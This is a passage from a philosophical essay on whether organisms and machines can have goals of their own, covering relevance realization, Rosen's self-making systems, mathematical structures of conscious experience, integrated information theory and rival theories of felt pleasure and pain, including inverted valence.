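With a utility of 2 for warm and 0 for cold, this gives 4/5 and 1/5, the lizard's original probabilities. If an engineer swaps the two utilities, the same equations describe a machine that seeks the cold. Active inference therefore doesn't determine what an agent wants, though it may be a good account of how perception and action work together.

Kapelko tries to be more specific by defining an agent's objective as a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and whatever other goals it has. But Kapelko chose these terms, and says the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

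### Can an algorithm work out what matters?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, think that theories of this kind all start too late. Before an organism can reduce its errors about the world, it has to pick out which of countless features of the world to keep track of. Active inference takes this for granted, they argue, and gives no justification for the probabilities the organism starts with. They call the ability to pick out what matters relevance realization, and claim that no algorithm or formal theory can capture it completely. Their argument has these steps:

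1. Organisms live in a "large world", where any number of features might matter and nobody could list them all in advance.

2. Algorithms work in a "small world", where someone has already fixed the symbols, the rules and what counts as a solution.

3. To solve a problem by following rules, an agent must first turn it into a well-defined problem. If it used an algorithm for that, the algorithm would need a well-defined problem of its own, and so on without end.

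4. Organisms do manage to turn vague problems into definite ones.

5. So they don't do it by means of an algorithm.

A mouse crossing a field might face an owl, a flood or something no mouse has ever met, so a complete list of possibilities is almost certainly impossible. But a rule can cover cases that nobody has listed, as when a chess program evaluates a position that has never occurred before. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the program's world is still small, because someone defined the board and pieces for it. They say the same of programs that learn to find patterns without labelled examples, since people still supply the framework for learning.

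The infinite regress is the weakest part of the argument. An agent can avoid it by having a built-in way to sort the relevant from the irrelevant, which it doesn't have to work out first. A bacterium, for example, has receptors that respond only to some chemicals. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe its responses as evolved habits with few alternatives and little flexibility. If an inherited habit can stop the regress in a bacterium, a built-in procedure could presumably stop it in a program. The regress therefore refutes the idea that agents discover everything relevant by searching for it, but not the idea that they are algorithms.

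A program might get its starting procedure from simulated evolution, as the bacterium got its receptors from real evolution. Jaeger and colleagues think the two differ in an important way, because a programmer defines in advance what can happen in a simulation, while real evolution creates possibilities that didn't exist before. Until there were trees, for example, nothing could live by nesting in them. But the rules of a simulation don't have to list everything that can happen in it. In John Conway's program the Game of Life, the rules determine only when each square of a grid switches on or off, yet people have found patterns in it that build copies of themselves. We don't know whether simple rules could also produce the endless novelty of real evolution.

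Jaeger and colleagues accept that a computer can imitate relevance realization to some extent, but claim that the imitation will always leave something out. They compare this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a computer can run a program step by step without leaving anything out, even if a given formal system can't prove every truth about that program, such as whether it will ever stop.

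They also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that organisms differ from machines because they make all their own catalysts. Rosen's simplest example has three catalysts. The first, f, turns food from outside, A, into B. The second, Φ, turns some of the B into f. B is the third, and it turns some of the f into Φ. Each catalyst depends on the others, so none can come first. Rosen concluded that no computer model could fully capture such a system.

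Gatherer and Galpin (2013), in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, simulated this loop on a computer. In some runs the amounts of each substance settled down, and in others every reaction eventually stopped. The same settings could occasionally lead to either result. Gatherer and Galpin decline to say that they have refuted Rosen, partly because his followers reject most translations of his scheme as inaccurate. The followers also accept that a computer can simulate such systems, but deny that a simulation has the same causal structure as an organism. *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* gives Rosen's idea a more realistic chemical form, with a catalyst that the system builds from three ingredients and has to keep replacing.

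*Genealogies of organizational closure*, by Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), defends Rosen and calls the attempts to refute him inconclusive. They argue that a rival model of his loop fails if every computation has to finish in a finite number of steps. But by that standard a program that displays the time isn't a computation either, because it runs until someone turns it off. They also appeal to Alan Turing's proof that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. That proof is about all programs at once, so it doesn't show that any particular bacterium is impossible to compute.

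Rubin and colleagues usefully separate three claims that people make by calling life "non-computable". The first is that no algorithm could produce an organism's behaviour. The second is that no finite set of axioms could capture every truth about the organism. The third is that a computational model might predict what an organism does but fail to explain its autonomy or what things mean to it. The third claim could be true even if the other two are false, and it is by far the most plausible. For example, a perfect simulation of a mouse might predict that it will run from an owl without explaining what makes the owl bad for the mouse.

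Researchers who model life are divided. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, calls Rosen's work "notoriously opaque" and points out that the inventors of a very similar theory illustrated it with a computer model. Stepney assumes that life inside a computer is possible, but says that no program yet maintains itself, pursues its own goals and keeps adapting in new ways. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) contradicts Jaeger and colleagues by claiming to formalize relevance realization. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that organisms use symbols and codes, but that agency also requires a fragile body that uses them to stay in existence.

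Another objection to computer models is that a simulation of life isn't life. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) repeats Searle's remark that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, and argues that a machine would have to be the relevant physical process and not merely represent it. This is right about storms but less clear for calculation, since a simulated calculator really does add. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, the philosopher Frances Egan rejects a similar accusation of confusing models with reality.

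Who is right may not matter much to whether the bacterium has goals of its own. In his *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that agency is a real property of organisms even though it arises from molecular mechanisms, just as freezing is real even though it arises from molecular interactions. If so, a bacterium could have its own goals even if a computer could predict everything it does.

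### From surviving to caring

Jaeger and colleagues treat survival as an organism's most basic standard, so the right thing for it to do is what keeps it alive. They add that only something that can die, or at least suffer damage, has a reason to act. But people often value things more than their lives. Suppose a woman's captors will spare her if she renounces her religion, but she refuses and they execute her. She understood her situation fully and used what she knew in a way that led to her death. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, she therefore resembles the mutant that swims away from food, even though she has not failed by any standard she accepts.

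Jaeger and colleagues can reply that survival is only the lowest standard, and that complex organisms develop many further goals. That is surely true, but then we can't infer from survival what those goals are or why they may override it. One could also reply that the woman is maintaining herself after all, because she is preserving her identity as a believer. But we can draw the boundary around that identity instead of her body only if we already know what she values.

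Parents who die for their children are easier to explain, because natural selection favours genes that protect copies of themselves. But an adoptive father may also run in front of a car to save a daughter he knows isn't related to him. Selection may explain why human beings can love a child so much, adopted or not, but it doesn't follow that the father was trying to spread his genes.

Suppose engineers leave a machine in a desert quarry. It runs on sunlight, digs up ore and makes replacements for all the parts that wear out, including the tools that make the parts. If we scrambled its map of the ore, it would soon break down, so the map has a high value on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. They suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of meaningful information, and by that definition the machine is one. Jaeger and colleagues would deny that a machine running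 a program could be an agent, but they might have to count this one as alive if it made all of itself.

But the machine could do all this without caring about anything. If a sandstorm buries it, a process that tended to continue has stopped, but it is hard to see who is worse off. One explanation is that caring requires feeling, which the machine lacks. As far as anyone knows, the bacterium doesn't mind dying, so it may lack feeling too, even though it repairs itself at least as well as the machine does.

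## Consciousness and felt value

If caring requires feeling, a theory of what matters to a system has to include valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience. One argument that caring does require feeling has three premises:

1. Something matters to a system only if it is good or bad from the system's own point of view.

2. Only a conscious system has a point of view.

3. Things are good or bad from a point of view only if they make experience feel good or bad.

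If all three are true, nothing matters to a system without good or bad feelings, however well it plans or repairs itself.

### Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the third premise. In *Reality+* (2022) he imagines Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, hear and think consciously, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. A Vulcan might still spend her life trying to prove a theorem or protect her neighbours. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill her for convenience, so a conscious being can matter even if nothing feels good or bad to her.

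Whether anything in the Vulcan's life is good or bad for her is a separate question. *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) leans toward the view that nothing in it is good or bad in itself. But lacking such goods may be bad for her compared with the life she could have, and if so, we would have strong moral reasons to give her feelings if we could. She could therefore matter morally, as Chalmers holds, even if her theorem does her no good.

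Chalmers's opponents also ask about zombies, imaginary beings that behave like us but have no experience. A zombie could work on the same theorem as the Vulcan. If aims matter without any feeling, the zombie's aims should matter too, which Chalmers doesn't accept. He can answer that the Vulcan is aware of her aim and the zombie is aware of nothing. The difference is real, but it is hard to see why being aware of an aim makes failure bad for someone who doesn't mind failing. An intermediate view is that experience matters if it presents someone with a reason to act. A Vulcan's experience would then matter if the theorem seemed worth proving to her.

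On all these views, we can't say what matters to a system without describing its experience, so we need to know whether experience has a mathematical structure.

### Three colours

Suppose a man rates how different three colours look to him, from 0 for identical to 10 for as different as possible. He gives red and orange a 3, red and blue a 7, and orange and blue an 8. We can draw these ratings as a triangle with a colour at each corner and sides of 3, 7 and 8. If red is at (0, 0) and orange at (3, 0), blue can go at about (−1, 6.9). This drawing is a small quality space, in which colours that look more alike are closer together. Some ratings can't be drawn this way. If he had rated the three pairs 2, 3 and 9, no triangle would fit, because 9 is more than 2 + 3.

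Researchers do this with many more colours. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kawakita and colleagues, who collected similarity judgements for 93 colours. A computer looked for the best match between two people's colour spaces, without assuming that one person's red corresponds to the other's red. People with typical colour vision seem to share a structure, and the method can also detect differences such as red–green colour blindness.

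But a structure can describe experience without being part of it. Researchers have usually required only that the elements of the structure correspond to aspects of experience and that its axioms hold. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, show that these conditions are too weak. For example, alphabetical order satisfies every axiom for an ordering of colours but has nothing to do with how they look. We could also multiply every distance in a structure by 2, or by any other positive number, and the new structure would still meet the conditions. Even incompatible structures can meet them. One might treat every colour as separate from all the others, while another divides the same colours into two arbitrary groups.

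Kleiner and Ludwig therefore add a condition. A relation belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the relation is not preserved. They illustrate this with three coloured chips, one of which is a fixed reference. Suppose the reference is red, the left chip is blue and the right chip is orange. Write

blue < orange

to mean that blue looks less similar to red than orange does. If we swap the two chips, the left one is now orange and the right one blue. The left chip is no longer less similar to red than the right one, and the man no longer experiences it that way. Now suppose we instead replace blue with green and orange with pink. As long as green looks less like red than pink does, the relation still holds, and so does his experience of the left chip as the less similar one. The relation and this aspect of his experience behave alike under every change,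 so the relation passes. Alphabetical order fails because no aspect of how the chips look comes and goes with it.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the relation is an ordering. For it to be one, if a first colour looks less similar to red than a second does, and the second less similar than a third, the first must look less similar to red than the third. Kleiner and Ludwig assume this for their example, but note that whether it always holds is an empirical question.

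They don't think the distances in the triangle are part of experience. Distances are real numbers, which mathematicians usually construct from infinite sequences of fractions, and nothing in the experience of red and blue seems to correspond to such a sequence. On this view, the man's experience may include the fact that orange is closer to red than blue is, but the numbers 3 and 7 are only tools for describing it.

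### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the qualities of our own perceptions, but only the structure of the physical world that causes them. The mathematician Max Newman argued in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this left us knowing almost nothing about that world. He first explains that two systems have the same structure when we can pair their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from knowing someone.

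Now suppose a theory says only that the world contains four objects, and that some relation links one of them to each of the others and links no other pair. Call the objects a, α, β and γ. In Russell's logic a relation is just a set of pairs, so we can choose these:

(a, α), (a, β), (a, γ)

If all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains, because we can give any collection with the right number of members any structure we like. For example, we can give any four objects the structure that a theory of four objects requires, so we learn from the theory only that there are four.

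Newman answered the objection that a list of pairs is not a real relation. Once the four objects have names, he argued, "written in letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links the same pairs. Excluding trivial relations like this one would require comparing the importance of relations, which we cannot do if we know only which objects they link. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as events being next to each other in space and time.

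Russell agreed with Newman in a letter printed in Grattan-Guinness's *Logic, Topology and Physics* (2012), saying he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He had always assumed that perceptions and unperceived events are continuous in space and time, and had not noticed that his own statements appeared to deny it.

Kleiner applies Newman's objection to experience in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*. Suppose a theory implies that a bat's experience has a certain structure. If this means only that some relation between the bat's qualities has that structure, we learn from the theory only how many qualities there are. With people, we can avoid the problem by pointing to an example of the relation we mean, such as the likeness between red and orange. This doesn't work with bats and machines, because they do not share our language in the way it requires.

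Some philosophers conclude that experience must have intrinsic qualities, which no structure captures. Kleiner replies that we need only a stricter meaning for "the structure of experience". Kleiner and Ludwig's criterion requires some feature of the bat's experience to change whenever the relation is not preserved. We can't create such a feature by listing pairs, so the claim that the bat's experience has this relation is no longer empty.

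This is a good reply, but Kleiner admits that it can't always tell relations apart, because it identifies a relation by the changes that preserve it, and the same changes can preserve different relations. For instance, any change that preserves "less similar to red than" also preserves "more similar to red than", since one is the reverse of the other. This hardly matters for colours, but it matters a great deal for felt value, because the approach can't distinguish "feels better than" from "feels worse than".

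### A structure that exists for the system

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is an attempt to find a structure that a system has whether or not anyone describes it. Its supporters start with properties they think every experience must have, such as being a single whole and existing for the one who has it. They conclude that a physical system can have these properties only if it has causal effects on itself that it would lose if it were cut into parts. A number called Φ (phi) measures how much it would lose.

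Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Their current positions together determine their next ones, but if we cut the wires between them, neither can determine the other's next position. If each switch instead kept its own position, separating them would make no difference, and the pair would have a Φ of 0. A chain in which signals only travel forwards also has a Φ of 0, because the later parts never affect the earlier ones.

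The theory also identifies the quality of an experience with a Φ-structure, which describes what each combination of parts determines about the system's past and future, and how these effects overlap. Hendren, Tononi and colleagues think this answers Newman's objection. They argue that red has its quality because of its own internal structure, and that this explains why it looks more like orange than like blue.

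The theory avoids Newman's objection about the physical system because it specifies that the relations are causal. But Kleiner objects that the theory doesn't explain how to translate a Φ-structure into a description of what the system feels. Hendren and colleagues give such accounts for the experience of space, time and objects, which we can partly break down by introspection. They can't do this for red, which seems to have no parts, and they call their current account of colour a placeholder.

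Integrated information theory puts pain in the same group as colour, so it does not yet explain why pain feels bad. Its measure, Φ, doesn't capture how good or bad an experience feels either. Φ is supposed to measure how much experience there is, and an hour of agony might contain as much as an hour of joy.

A more basic challenge is the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. Suppose a lamp turns on or off whenever someone presses a button. We could build it with a single switch that feeds its present position back into itself, or with a chain of a hundred stages, each of which works out whether the lamp should be on after one more press and passes the answer forward. For up to a hundred presses, nobody could tell the two apart from outside. Similarly, for any network with feedback, we can build one without feedback that does the same things over a limited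 time, though it may have to be enormous.

According to integrated information theory, a network with feedback may be conscious but one without feedback never is, even if both produce the same outputs, such as a report of seeing red. Doerig and colleagues argue that we can test theories of consciousness only against what subjects report or do, so no experiment could support the claim that only one of these networks is conscious. They conclude that the theory is either false or outside science.

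Defenders reply that we can first test the theory on human brains, where we have good reason to trust reports, and then apply it to other systems. Scientists often extend a theory this way to things they can't observe. But critics can ask why the human evidence should favour this theory over one that makes consciousness depend only on what a system does. The critics' argument also applies to every other theory on which a system's internal workings make a difference. Anyone who is sure that a huge table of stored answers would feel nothing will therefore suspect that the argument rules out too much.

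The experiments so far have had mixed results. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published a test of integrated information theory and global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The researchers used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people looking at faces, objects and letters. As supporters of integrated information theory had predicted, areas at the back of the brain carried information about an image for as long as it was visible. But these areas did not stay synchronized with one another, although the supporters had predicted that they would. Some predictions of the workspace theory failed too.

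Neither result tests the mathematics directly, because nobody can calculate the Φ-structure of a human brain. As a practical substitute, doctors can measure how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. The response is more complex when people are awake than when they are in dreamless sleep, but other theories can also explain this.

### Good, bad and neutral

The simplest way to represent valence is to give each experience a number, v, which is positive if the experience feels good, negative if it feels bad and 0 if it feels neutral. We can multiply all these numbers by the same positive number, but we can't add a constant, because that might give a mild pain a positive number.

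In this respect valence differs from utility, whose zero is arbitrary. Suppose one woman must choose between a headache and a migraine, and another between an excellent wine and a good one. In each case we can give the preferred option a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. The valences might be −2 and −7 for the first woman, and 5 and 2 for the second. Their utility functions are the same, although both of the first woman's options feel bad.

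A single number may still be too simple. Someone who eats a very hot curry may enjoy it and suffer at the same time. If the pleasure counts as 5 and the pain as −4, the total is 1, the same as for a mildly pleasant cup of tea, but the experiences are very different. We could keep two numbers for each experience, but we would then need to know how pleasure and pain combine.

These numbers don't explain why anything feels good. Some researchers think the explanation is prediction error, the difference between what someone gets and what she expected. If a gamble offers an even chance of £10 or nothing, she expects £5 on average. Winning gives an error of 10 − 5 = 5, and losing gives 0 − 5 = −5.

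In "A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being" (2014), Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested a mathematical model of momentary happiness. They had 26 people choose between gambles and guaranteed payments, and regularly asked them how happy they were. The answers depended more on recent expectations and prediction errors (the differences between actual and expected rewards) than on total winnings, and the influence of these expectations and errors faded over later rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones.

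There is good evidence that surprises affect reported mood, but it does not show that good feeling consists in prediction error. A tenth painful injection still hurts even if the patient knows from the first nine exactly how it will feel. Simple learning programs also calculate prediction errors, but few people think these programs suffer when a reward is smaller than expected.

Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed a related account in 2013. In their theory, valence depends on how fast free energy is falling. Free energy is a quantity that stands in for the surprise in active inference. Leaving out the details, this gives

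valence = −(change in surprise) / (time taken)

If surprise falls from 5 bits to 3 in one second and rises back to 5 in the next, valence is 2 and then −2. The positive value fits the pleasure of suddenly understanding a puzzle. But a toothache that stays equally bad for a week would have a valence of 0 for most of that time. People with chronic pain may have stopped expecting relief years ago, so repeated disappointment may not explain why their pain still feels bad.

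In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Edward Johnson assumes that every experience corresponds exactly to some mathematical object, and conjectures that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. A symmetry is a way of rearranging a structure that leaves all its relations unchanged. A square has eight symmetries, counting rotations, reflections and leaving it alone, while an irregular four-sided figure has only the last of these.

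Johnson's supporters often point to music. When two notes have frequencies in the ratio 3:2, their combined sound wave repeats after two cycles of the lower note. At a ratio of 45:32, it repeats only after 32 cycles, and many listeners find it harsh. Repetition is a kind of symmetry, so by this argument the more symmetrical sound is more pleasant. However, Josh McDermott and colleagues reported in 2016 that the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon and had little contact with Western music, found harsh chords as pleasant as smooth ones.

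Johnson could answer that the symmetry that matters is in the experience, and that the same sound may produce different experiences in different listeners. This is a fair answer, but if it is right, the musical evidence supports the conjecture only weakly. To test the conjecture properly, we would have to calculate the structure of someone's experience, and no existing theory allows us to do that for a human brain. Johnson also needs to explain where pleasure ends and pain begins. An object with fewer symmetries might correspond to a less pleasant experience, but we can't tell from the number of symmetries which experiences are neutral and which are bad.

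### The same behaviour with opposite feelings

Suppose Ines and Eva behave in exactly the same way. Both snatch their hands away from a hot stove, cry out and are more careful next time. Both sink into a warm bath with every sign of pleasure. But Ines finds the stove painful and the bath pleasant, while for Eva the feelings are reversed. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case with colours, in which one person sees red where another sees green. Eva's reversal, called inverted valence, is more disturbing because she suffers every time she takes a bath and nobody can tell from her behaviour.

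Many philosophers think this case is impossible. On a functionalist view, a feeling is bad partly because it makes someone want it to stop. Eva's feeling at the stove makes her pull her hand away, dread the next burn and warn her children, so on this view it is a bad feeling. Seeing red isn't closely tied to any particular behaviour, which makes inverted colours easier to imagine. Some medical evidence supports the link between unpleasantness and behaviour. A few people with brain damage say that they feel pain but don't mind it, and they often fail to protect themselves from injury.

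This doesn't prove that the two could never separate. Someone might think that Eva's feelings are side effects of her brain, with no influence on what she does. Anyone who thinks this has to accept that Eva could be in agony in the bath while sincerely telling a friend that it is lovely, and presumably believing it. They therefore have to accept that a person can be completely wrong about whether she is in agony.

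William James gave another argument in *The Principles of Psychology*. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, natural selection would have had no reason to match pleasure with what helps us and pain with what harms us, and burns could just as easily feel pleasant. The match we find is therefore evidence that feelings do affect behaviour. Inverted people are thus unlikely to exist, though they may still be possible. The argument also gives little evidence about a machine whose feelings, if it has any, did not evolve.

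Theories of valence disagree about this case. If Ines's and Eva's brains process information in the same way, they make the same prediction errors, so a theory that defines good feeling in terms of prediction errors implies that they feel the same. This conclusion follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence against inversion. A minus sign in the calculation isn't evidence either, because we can reinterpret rewards as penalties, as with the chess program's scores, without changing what a system does.

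If Johnson's conjecture is right, Ines and Eva could feel differently if their brains produced the same behaviour through different internal structures. Integrated information theory also allows this, because in that theory the quality of experience depends on internal causes. But the unfolding argument applies again. Ines and Eva give the same reports, so a researcher who relies on reports couldn't tell if the stove hurt only one of them.

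Suppose we nevertheless knew the valences. For Ines, the stove might be −8, a cup of tea 1 and the bath 3. For Eva, they would be 8, −1 and −3. The stove and the bath differ by 11 for both women, and the other differences match too, so their experiences form the same quality space. "Feels better than" puts the three experiences in the order bath, tea, stove for Ines, and in the opposite order for Eva. But the two orders have the same abstract structure, because each simply ranks three things from first to last.

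Kleiner and Ludwig's criterion can show that something in Ines's experience corresponds to the ordering, but it can't show which end of the ordering is the good one. Any change in her experience that preserves "feels better than" also preserves "feels worse than", so we need to know more than the structure to tell the two apart. This is again Newman's conclusion that we have to know some relation directly.

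Real pleasures and pains may not mirror each other so perfectly. Perhaps pains have more varied structures than pleasures, or are easier to locate in the body. If so, researchers with a theory that could calculate the structure of experience might find a pain-like structure in Eva's brain whenever she takes a bath. But they would first have to learn which structures go with pain by studying people who say they are in pain, and assume that most of these people are not like Eva.

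Kleiner (2019) explains in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* why this assumption is hard to avoid. We have no reasonable way to identify some aspects of experience across different people, although we can compare the relations between them. Two people can agree that orange is more like red than blue is without being able to check that they see the same red. Ines and Eva can agree that the bath feels better than the stove, but they would be using "better" for opposite feelings.
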